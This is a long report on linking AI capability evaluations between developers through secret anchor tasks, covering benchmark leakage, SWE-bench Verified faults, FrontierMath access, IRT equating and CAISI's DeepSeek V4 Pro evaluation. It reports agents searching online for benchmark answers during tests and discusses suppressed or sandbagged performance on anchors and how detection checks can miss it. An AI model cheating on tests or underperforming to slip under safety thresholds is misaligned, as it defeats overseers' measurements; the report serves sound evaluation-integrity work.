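A custodian could require every developer to run the anchors with the same scaffold and budget, or let each developer use whatever setup gets the best performance from its model. Official guidance allows either approach. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as a record of preliminary practices for testing language models and agents. The NAAIMES guide draws three principles for test conditions from the draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled.

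The guide says scoring should always be comparable, but the prompts and settings used to generate answers should depend on the test's purpose. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt them to the model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its ability. The guide leaves most questions about agent scaffolds to other documents, so it does not settle the choice for long cyber tasks.

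A fixed setup rules out one company's better software as the cause of a difference between two scores, though the setup may suit one model better. A best-effort setup comes closer to what a skilled and determined user could get from a model, but its scores also depend on the developer's skill and willingness to try. The survey of agent research found that companies' own reported scores were 2 to 4 percentage points higher than those from the best open scaffolds, and attributed the difference to the companies' private scaffolds.

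Running the anchors both ways gives more information than either method alone. Suppose the fixed setup gives the average log-odds from the opening example, and both models do better with their developers' own setups:

| Average log-odds on the anchors | A's model | B's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setup | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Developer's best setup | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

B's model gains 0.7 from its developer's own scaffold, and A's gains 0.3. B may have better engineers, or the fixed scaffold may have suited B's model badly. The custodian could check by running each model in the other company's scaffold, if the companies were willing to share them. If A's model also gained 0.7 in B's scaffold, B's engineering would be the likely explanation.

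The developers can use the fixed runs to compare the models. But if they run their own tasks with their best setups, they need anchor results from those same setups to link the suites. In the example, the best-effort runs show that B's tasks are on average 1.2 logits harder than A's. With anchor results from the fixed runs, the developers would calculate 0.8 and underestimate the difference by 0.4 logits.

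The fixed runs also give some protection against a developer that prefers a low score. If the developer's best-effort runs score lower than runs with a plain shared scaffold, the developer has not tried hard enough. This check fails if the developer can weaken both sets of runs, for example by leaving refusals on, so someone else would have to run or supervise at least the fixed ones.

Using two setups need not raise the computing bill if they cost about the same per attempt, because the attempts can be split between them. With ten anchors and s = 0.6, splitting 100 attempts per task into 50 under each setup raises the linking error for each comparison from the 0.21 calculated earlier to 0.23.

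Best effort makes secrecy harder. Developers improve a setup by reading failed attempts and adjusting prompts and tools. If they do this on the anchors, they will fit the setup to those tasks. NAAIMES calls tuning on the same tasks that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work, and suggests setting aside 70% to 80% of a benchmark for tuning. A custodian with ten anchors would then have to write 23 to 40 more tasks for practice. It would be less work for developers to tune on their own tasks, which should resemble the anchors anyway, and freeze the setup before running the first anchor.

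## SWE-bench Verified and leakage into training data

SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks, became a shared part of many AI developers' test suites without anyone planning it. OpenAI helped create it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. By then, models from at least three companies had been trained on some of the answers, and many of the tests used to grade the tasks were faulty.

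### How the benchmark spread

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench tasks in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, as one measure of how well a model can work autonomously. But some tasks were impossible, which made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three people judging each. OpenAI rejected a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68%, and picked 500 of the rest. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original tasks and 33% on the new set.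 OpenAI warned even then that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

The benchmark became a standard metric in announcements of new models, though developers didn't all run the same tasks. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, notes that GPT-5's results covered 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covered 489. Developers commonly left out tasks that did not run reliably on their machines.

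### Faulty tests and exposed answers

In the six months before OpenAI's decision, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two investigations, one of the grading and one of the models' exposure to the tasks during training.

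The audit of the grading covered 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

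The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

To test whether models had seen the tasks in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each one. GPT-5 was given the solution and had 15 turns to elicit details that the other model could know only from training. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models under test reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited both when given only a task's ID. OpenAI published examples but did not report how often this happened, so the effect on each model's score remains unknown.

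In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts revealed small parts of each problem report and asked the model what else it remembered. Every model showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled the actual fix or the hidden tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is probably the better guide to leakage, because a model can often guess which file needs changing. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), an earlier study found that models named the right file up to 76% of the time on the benchmark, but also up to 53% on code from outside it.

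Exposure in training data and faulty grading can reinforce each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description omits. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. A model that hasn't seen the later version will usually fail such a task, however capable it is, so an anchor task with this flaw would measure exposure more than skill.

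A leaked anchor block would bias a comparison between two companies' models only if the leak helped one company's models more than the other's. *E2E-SWE* (2026), which asks models to rebuild public programs from a description, measured how much of the models' code matched the original in 12-token stretches. More than half matched on 24 to 30 tasks for each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, on two tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, and on none for eight other models. The four Claude models come from the same company, so a custodian would have to check each model and not just each developer.

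Grading can also be too lenient. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review solutions that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of these solutions.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new tasks specifically for testing models. A secret anchor block would also need newly written tasks, because anyone can find the answers to tasks copied from public code.

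### How a secret anchor can leak

Newly written, unpublished tasks do not leak the way SWE-bench Verified did, but they can still become public piece by piece. A developer might quote an anchor in a system card to show what its model can do, or a researcher might post a solution.

Evaluation logs create a second copy of the anchor tasks, because the log of an agent's run contains the task, every step the model took and often the answer. Teams share logs to find faults, as the government institutes did in their 2024 pilot. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, uses AI models to review its logs for cheating and gives those models the official solutions for comparison. A company that later collects its stored text for training could include such logs by accident.

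When an outside body tests a model on the developer's servers, it sends the developer every task. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the organization once typed private mathematics problems into companies' web apps by hand because the models had no programming interface yet. With an anchor block, the developer runs the tasks itself and would normally see all of them, unless they are protected by confidential computing (hardware that hides data from the machine's operator). A contract can forbid the developer to keep the prompts, but outsiders would struggle to verify compliance.

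Contractors write, solve and check the tasks. OpenAI's audits suggest that careful checking takes five or six engineers per task. For ten anchors, a custodian could have the same six people check all ten, or use six different people for each, so that 60 people know one task each. Splitting the work limits what any one person can reveal, but the custodian has to trust more people.

Models with internet access may look for answers during the test. CAISI found agents searching for solutions to Cybench's hacking challenges and estimated that at least 0.3% of runs succeeded through cheating. In another case, agents found an answer that CAISI had accidentally left in a configuration file. After Scale AI blocked access to the website that hosted several benchmarks, models' scores fell by about 15%, according to CAISI. Even when the answer is secret, a search query can reveal part of the task to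 whoever runs the search engine, and something close to the answer may be online. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one unpublished mathematics problem apparently by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about.

Practice on similar tasks is the hardest route to detect. An engineer who has read a model's failed attempts at an anchor could write training exercises that require the same steps with different names and details. No text from the anchor would enter the training data. The engineer might not intend to cheat, since finding a weakness and training the model to overcome it is ordinary work.

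### FrontierMath's owner and its held-out problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test AI models. Epoch AI kept almost all of the problems secret from everyone except OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about. An Epoch AI statement on the web page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* mentions a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material.

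OpenAI had access that its competitors lacked, though none of this shows that it broke the agreement. An anchor block with the same terms would be open to the kind of unequal exposure that distorts a link. The held-out problems allow a check, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on them with its results on the problems OpenAI could access.

| | OpenAI had the solutions | Solutions held out |
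|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (main set) | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. But the check is weak, because a rough 95% interval for the 10-point difference in the main set runs from −5 to 25 points, so a large advantage remains possible. OpenAI also had the text of the held-out problems in the main set, but not their solutions. In Tier 4 it had neither, so that comparison is cleaner.

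Secrecy also means that few outsiders can spot mistakes, as FrontierMath shows. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it had addressed errors in 42% of all problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. It kept the old version separate. A custodian would have to do the same, because a corrected anchor may differ in difficulty from the original and no longer links old results to new ones.

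### Compromised anchors in exams

Anchors are more exposed than other exam questions because they appear in several tests. Jurich, DeMars and Goodman (2012), in *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating*, simulated what happens when some candidates have seen them beforehand. Cheating raised the scores of everyone who took the compromised test, including those who had not cheated.

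An earlier thesis, *The impact of cheating on IRT equating* (Jurich, 2011), simulated two tests of 100 questions, including 20 anchors, with 3,000 candidates for each test. Some candidates in the second group had seen some or all of the anchors, which added 0.5 to their probability of correctly answering each anchor they had seen. The table shows the average error in the second group's scores under one common method of linking.

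| Anchors exposed | Candidates who cheated | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.0 |
| 5 of 20 | 10% | 0.8 |
| 5 of 20 | 50% | 4.3 |
| 20 of 20 | 10% | 3.6 |
| 20 of 20 | 50% | 19.0 |

Honest candidates gained because the cheats' good results on the anchors made the whole group look more able. The group's results on the other 80 questions, where nobody had cheated, then seemed low by comparison. The link therefore overestimated the difficulty of those questions and gave everyone extra credit for them.

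External anchors, which don't count towards the score, did not prevent this. When half the candidates had seen five of these anchors and the two groups were equally able, cheaters and honest candidates both gained about 3 points. Jurich tried five ways of calculating the link, and none came close to removing the error in the worst case.

Similarly, once leaked anchors have set the distance between developer A's scale and B's, every model that A places on the common scale has the same error, even an older model that never saw the anchors. The leak in the simulation may also be milder than leakage into training data, because at most half of the simulated candidates had seen the anchors, whereas a model that has learned an answer in training can use it in every run.

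### Leakage and suppression in the opening example

In the opening example, the average log-odds on the ten anchors was 0.8 for A's model and 1.6 for B's, so B's model led by 0.8. Suppose three anchors leak to A and become 2 logits easier for its model. A's average rises by 3 × 2/10 = 0.6, and B's lead shrinks to 0.2. If A's training instead suppresses its model's performance on those three anchors, making them 2 logits harder, A's average falls by 0.6 and B's lead appears to grow to 1.4. The success rates below are for an anchor of average difficulty.

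| | A's success on seven anchors | A's success on the other three | A's average log-odds | B's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 69% | 69% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Three leaked | 69% | 94% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Three suppressed | 69% | 23% | 0.2 | 1.4 |

A high score on a dangerous-capability test can be bad for A, so A has a reason to find and report a leak. A has no such reason to look for suppression, which makes its model look safer.

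Suppose A and B agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it is above 0 on B's scale. With a correct link, A's model is at 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and needs them. With the three anchors suppressed, it appears to be at 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4, so it doesn't get them. A's results on its own tasks don't change, so they don't reveal the problem.

A developer could deliberately suppress its model's performance on the anchors only if it knew them, which would require a leak. It could then train the model to refuse those tasks or get them wrong. Suppression could also happen by accident, if A's safety training covered the topics of those three anchors more thoroughly than the topics of its own tasks. Training that removes dangerous knowledge across the board would also make the model do worse on A's own tasks, so the link would correctly show a less capable model.

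The custodian can't tell from the gap between the companies which of them the problem comes from. If the three anchors had been in the training data of B's model and were 2 logits easier for it, B's lead would also appear to be 1.4. The custodian could tell the two cases apart by running the anchors on openly available models trained before the tasks existed. If the three anchors were no harder than the rest for those models, a success rate of 23% for A's model would look suspicious.

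### What the defences can detect or prevent

A marker string, or canary, is a unique run of random characters placed in every file of a test. Developers can remove any document that contains it from their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by such markers, along with password protection. Filtering prevents accidental training on complete copies, but it misses copied or reworded tasks that lack the marker. A developer could also use the marker to search its stored data for the anchors.

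Several checks look for signs that a model has memorised its answers. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared successful solutions with the official ones and found little overlap, but notes that this does not rule out exposure. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes giving the model the same task in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will stay the same while a reasoned one will vary. A short task with one obvious solution could fail that check even if it had not leaked. OpenAI's method of questioning gives the solutions to the model that asks the questions. This would expose secret anchors unless the custodian ran that model on its own machines. All these checks can miss training on similar tasks, and none is designed to find suppression.

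The custodian can detect a shift in either direction by writing new tasks that need the same skills and comparing B's lead on the old anchors with its lead on the new tasks. The new tasks can be harder than the old ones, since that affects both models. If the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.6, as in the earlier calculations, comparing ten old anchors with ten new tasks has a standard error of √(0.36/10 + 0.36/10), or 0.27. A shift of 0.6 is 2.2 times that, so a conventional significance test would detect it about six times in ten. Practice on similar tasks weakens the comparison because it may also help the model with the new tasks.

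The custodian can also look for unusual response patterns, such as a model that fails easy tasks and passes hard ones. In the example, interference with three anchors would raise the standard deviation of the differences between the companies from 0.6 to about 1.1. But A could instead shift all ten anchors by 0.6 logits, which would change the average by the same amount without changing the standard deviation, as with the shift that misled NAEP in 1986.

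Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found the same weakness in an experiment on harmful requests. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every request or only on some. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, a check of response patterns caught at least 90% of the runs with selective caution but only 35% of those with uniform caution. A second check, which compared the model's overall result with its earlier ones, caught 84% of the uniform cases.

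These rates may not carry over to anchors. The experiment used 196 requests and measured refusals rather than skill. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also did not test models trained to evade the checks. A developer's new model has no earlier results, and people expect it to be more capable than the last one.

A custodian could get around that last problem by comparing the anchors with A's own tasks. The custodian could use an older model of A's, trained before the anchors existed, to measure how hard they are on A's scale. In the example, their average difficulty is 0.2. If it is 0.8 for A's new model, something has made the anchors harder relative to the rest of the suite. This comparison would reveal even a uniform shift. It fails if A holds its model back on both sets of tasks, and a real change in the model's strengths could cause a false alarm.

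### Replacing anchors without losing the scale

Once the custodian finds an exposed anchor, it can retire that task for every developer. In the example, the other seven anchors give the correct gap of 0.8, with a linking error of 0.23 instead of 0.19. Developers should not each choose which tasks to leave out. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened its SWE-bench results for signs of memorisation and excluded the tasks that it flagged. This is reasonable for one company's score, but two companies that did it separately would be left with different anchors. Retiring anchors can also unbalance the block. Li (2012) notes in *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items* that removing anchors whose difficulty has changed may leave a set that no longer resembles the whole test.

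Replacing some of the anchors in every round limits the damage from undetected leaks. If the custodian replaces four of ten anchors each year, none needs to stay in use for more than three years. The custodian could publish the retired anchors so that outsiders can check them for faults, except where the task itself could help someone cause harm.

The six remaining anchors connect one year's scale to the next. If the custodian replaced all ten at once, it could still use the new block to compare A's latest model with B's. But a year-on-year fall in success rates could mean either harder tasks or weaker models, and nobody would know where last year's safety threshold lay on the new scale. With six old anchors, the custodian can place this year's models on the old scale, then use their results to estimate how hard the four new tasks are.

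Each such step adds error. If the anchors' results are as inconsistent between years as they are between companies, six anchors give an error of 0.6/√6, or 0.24, and four yearly steps give about 0.49. A hidden leak can cause a larger error. Suppose three of the six old anchors have become 2 logits easier for A's models. Those models would look 1 logit too capable, and if the custodian used only their results to rate the new tasks, the new tasks would look 1 logit too hard. That error would stay in the scale even after the custodian retired the leaked anchors. The custodian should therefore rate new tasks with several companies' models and check the old anchors for leaks before each replacement.

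Old models, like old tasks, can provide the overlap. When Epoch AI changed its testing setup for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it retested key models. A stored model can't have trained on tasks written after its training ended, so leaks of the new anchors can't affect its score. But it may be too weak to provide much information about them. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 2.6 logits in eight months. A model that far behind would solve about 7% of tasks that the newest models solve half the time, and the custodian would need many runs, or some easier new anchors, to place it accurately.

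## The US evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro with tasks withheld from developers

In April 2026 CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro partly on tasks withheld from developers. Withholding tasks is the surest way to stop developers from training on them. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the model with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI published its results on May 1 and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

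The evaluation combined secret tasks, an IRT scale and controlled test conditions, all of which an anchor block would need, though CAISI ran every model itself. (By November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) was using the name CAISSI for the centre.)

### How CAISI built its scale

The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Seven are public. The other two are PortBench and the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI wrote PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another language. ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and a few third parties may have seen the semi-private ones.

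CAISI fitted the one-parameter IRT model to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The extra benchmarks add older models to the fit. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model, lists the older tests used in a later version of the fit, including Cybench and Humanity's Last Exam.

CAISI gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Without weights, the benchmarks with the most tasks would dominate the fit. If only the nine benchmarks are counted, each of the 30 mathematics problems in OTIS-AIME-2025 has about 11 times the weight of each of the 489 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. ARC-AGI-2 gets a fifth of the total weight because it is the only test of abstract reasoning, and PortBench gets a tenth. A tester who left out abstract puzzles as irrelevant would get a different gap between the same two models. CAISI's July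 results leave out ARC-AGI-2 and add ExploitBench, so scores from the two reports may not be on quite the same scale.

For long tasks, CAISI ran all the models in one simple scaffold and limited the tokens they could use. It counted output tokens in full, new input tokens at 23%, and all input tokens at a further 2%, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. A run with 200,000 output tokens, 400,000 new input tokens and 10 million input tokens in total would count as 492,000 weighted tokens, just under the limit of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. The limit was 1 million for PortBench and for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges.

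CAISI followed DeepSeek's advice on other settings, including the system prompt and temperature. It checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Such settings can affect scores even in short tests. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt recommended by its developer, Z.ai.

One of the nine scores for V4 Pro is partly a prediction. V4 Pro attempted only some of the hacking challenges, so CAISI used the IRT model to impute a score of 32% for the whole set. The calculation might go like this, with invented numbers. V4 Pro solves 40 of the 100 challenges it attempts, so its log-odds are −0.4. If the other 185 are 0.6 logits harder, its log-odds on them should be −1.0, a success rate of 27%. That adds about 50 expected successes, for a total of 90 out of 285, or 32%. The estimate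 will be wrong if V4 Pro is unusually good or bad at the kinds of challenge it did not attempt. CAISI gives no margin of error for the imputed score.

### What a gap of 460 points means

V4 Pro scored 800 points on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95% margin of 28 points. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time.

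The factor of three is rounded. In July, CAISI described the scale as a tenfold increase in odds for every 400 points, which makes the gap a factor of 14 in odds. The gap is then between 2.5 and 2.6 logits. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin on the gap is about 40 points, so even with the rounded factor of three, the gap could be a factor of 10 to 16.

None of the six benchmarks outside mathematics shows such a large ratio. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%, an odds ratio of about 4.5. The ratio shrinks because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. For example, if a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks at difficulties of −4, 0 and 4, and two models have abilities of 1.25 and −1.25, the stronger model's odds of solving any given task are about 12 times the weaker one's. But both models solve nearly all the easy tasks and few of the hard ones, so their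 average scores are 61% and 39%, which give an odds ratio of only 2.5.

Developers that linked their suites through average scores would make this mistake, and its size would depend on how much task difficulty varied within each suite.

### Public and withheld tasks compared

The table shows the scores of GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro on six of the nine benchmarks. Scores are given to one decimal place where the July report repeats them. Both models scored above 95% on the three mathematics tests, too close to perfect to show much about the gap between them.

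| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | Public | 79.0% | 73.5% | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81.0% | 73.6% | 0.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Public | 95.5% | 90.4% | 0.8 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 70.5% | 32% (imputed) | 1.6 |
| PortBench | Withheld | 78.0% | 43.8% | 1.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Withheld | 79% | 46% | 1.5 |

V4 Pro trails by more on both withheld benchmarks than on three of the four public ones, as one would expect if public tasks had leaked into its training data. But it trails by just as much on the fourth, the hacking challenges, which CAISI describes as public.

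The comparison with GPQA-Diamond is also weaker than it looks. The difference between 90% and 96% comes from a few questions, and CAISI's standard errors imply a 95% interval for that gap of roughly 0 to 1.6 logits. The PortBench gap is 0.7 logits wider, but the interval for this difference is −0.3 to 1.7. The gaps on the two software benchmarks, PortBench and SWE-bench Verified, differ more clearly, by 1.1 logits with an interval of about 0.5 to 1.7.

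These intervals treat each benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger pool. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of a technical publication on statistics for AI tests, calls success across such a pool "generalized accuracy" and success on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy". A difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is the relevant measure for an anchor block, because the anchors represent all the tasks in the suites they link.

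The wider gap on PortBench may reflect a difference in skill. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small repairs to existing Python projects, while PortBench tasks require producing a whole program. GPT-5.5 could be much better at long jobs and only slightly better at short repairs, even if neither model had seen any of the tasks.

Other models' results weaken the case that leakage into V4 Pro's training was the main cause. According to the July report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 60.7% on PortBench, which was withheld. V4 Pro trails Opus by 0.9 logits on SWE-bench Verified and 0.7 on PortBench. If exposure had inflated V4 Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified, we would expect the gap to be smaller there than on PortBench. Exposure could still explain the pattern if Opus gained at least as much from it, which is possible because OpenAI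 found that an earlier Opus model could reproduce some of the answers.

The spread of difficulty could also be part of the reason. If SWE-bench Verified has more tasks that every model solves or every model fails, the same difference in ability would produce a smaller gap there. The comparison is also harder because PortBench gives partial marks based on how many hidden tests a program passes.

To isolate the effect of secrecy, a tester needs public and withheld tasks of the same kind. ARC-AGI-2 has both, because the ARC Prize Foundation publishes some puzzles in the same format as the semi-private ones. If V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by much less on the published puzzles than on equally varied semi-private ones, leakage would be the likelier explanation. CAISI could run the same test with PortBench by publishing some of its tasks and, a year later, comparing scores on the published and withheld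 tasks.

Withholding tasks also protects them better from some developers than from others. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers, so DeepSeek received nothing. In the July evaluation, CAISI used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, whose operators had to receive the tasks. There is no sign that anyone trained on them, but any leak by this route would favour the American models. Cheating during a test can also differ between developers' models. When CAISI looked for agents that had found Cybench answers online, it identified three cases with OpenAI's GPT-5, one with OpenAI's o3, and none with the DeepSeek models it checked.

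### Links that arise by accident

CAISI can choose which models take which tests, whereas Epoch AI's method relies mainly on existing results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 average scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models that have taken both benchmark P and benchmark Q link the two, because their results show how much harder Q is than P. An analyst can then compare a model that took only P with one that took only Q.

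The formula resembles the one-parameter model but applies to whole benchmarks:

average score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is lower when a benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty, so it corrects for the shrinking ratio described above. In the example with three difficulties, a 2.5-logit gap in ability became 0.9 in the average scores, so α would be about 0.36. To set the scale's zero and unit, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

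This approach requires few resources and no access to individual tasks. Capability on the scale also predicted METR's time horizons well, accounting for 85% of the variance in their logarithms. But many of the scores came from outside sources that had used different scaffolds for different models. The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them.

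The links can also be skewed if the models that provide them are unrepresentative. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If only Claude models had taken both benchmarks, the fit would underestimate how hard SWE-bench Verified is for other models and overestimate how hard GeoBench is for them. An anchor block dominated by web attacks causes the same kind of error because its tasks are unrepresentative.

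*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how much can be learned from two such accidental links. Only seven models in its records had results on both the old and new versions of METR's time-horizon test. The estimated slope relating new results to old ones on a logarithmic scale was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version shifted every result by the same amount, so the higher estimate indicates that stronger models gained more from the change than weaker ones. A constant correction, such as the 0.8 added to everything on B's scale in the opening example, would be wrong in such a case.

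Six models linked MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of this link was 0.98 in log-odds but 1.31 in raw percentages, so whether it was close to 1 depended on the units. Both links had too few models to reliably detect a departure from 1 smaller than about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 shared models, and recommends choosing panels of shared models or shared tasks that cover the whole range of scores and several model families.

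A designed block would also remove developers' freedom to choose which results to publish. V4 Pro looked roughly equal to leading American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report. It did worse on several benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, and CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. If a model's log-odds vary around its general level with a standard deviation of 0.5 across 20 benchmarks, and its developer publishes the better half, the published results will on average make the model look 0.4 logits too capable, which is half the gap in the opening example. Analysts can't remove this bias by adding more models whose developers select in the same way. The bias does not arise if every developer runs the same anchors and reports all the results.

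The custodian could also choose anchors that are neither too easy nor too hard for current models and require the same scaffold for each. Epoch AI can do this only for the benchmarks it runs itself.

### Too few models

IRT was developed for tests taken by thousands of people, but CAISI had only 35 AI models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied IRT with few test takers and a great many questions, as is usual in AI testing. They took realistic difficulties and abilities from six well-known benchmarks, generated artificial results under three IRT models, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods, simulating 18,000 conditions in all.

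The classical methods were sometimes too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size gave unreliable rankings of models and estimates for individual tasks when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. AI models' abilities often don't follow one, because several companies release similar models at about the same time and older models are far behind.

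A rough calculation shows why both matter. If each of 35 models attempts a task once and has an even chance of solving it, the task's difficulty has a standard error of 0.34 logits, even if the models' abilities are known exactly. If 30 of the models are instead 3 logits above the task and only five are level with it, the standard error rises to 0.62, because the 30 strong models nearly always succeed and so provide little information. The average difficulty of ten such anchors has a standard error of about 0.2, as large as the linking error calculated earlier for ten anchors. Repeated runs reduce this error, but not the error from individual models' peculiar strengths.

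These problems don't necessarily undermine CAISI's ranking. The one-parameter model uses only one number per task, and errors in many tasks' difficulties partly cancel when CAISI estimates a model's overall ability. The difficulty estimates for individual tasks are less reliable, and an anchor block depends on a small number of them. Expert judgement is a poor substitute for these estimates. In an analysis of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard the question writers thought a question was and how hard it was for the models.

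Analysts can check whether the one-parameter model suits their data by counting reversals, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) does. A reversal occurs when a generally stronger AI model does worse than a weaker one on the same task, or when an AI model does worse on a generally easier task than on a harder one. Some reversals are normal. If one AI model's ability is half a logit above a task's difficulty, another's is half a logit below, and each tries the task once, there is about a 14% chance that only the weaker one will succeed. Many more reversals than the fitted abilities and difficulties predict would suggest that the tasks require different skills. Counting either kind of reversal requires every AI model's result on every task, which CAISI did not include in its report.

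### Who can check a secret test

Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, and its tasks may contain faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. CAISI is also part of the US government, which competes with China in AI, so some readers will want independent evidence that an American model leads by 34 percentage points. CAISI committed in advance to a fixed list of benchmarks, which rules out one kind of bias, but the tasks could still be faulty or badly chosen.

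DeepSeek upgraded V4 Pro in August, according to China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026), so CAISI's scores describe an older version. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the upgraded version. DeepSeek paid for that assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Other testers have to use different tasks from CAISI's, so only CAISI can find out whether the upgrade narrowed the gap on PortBench.

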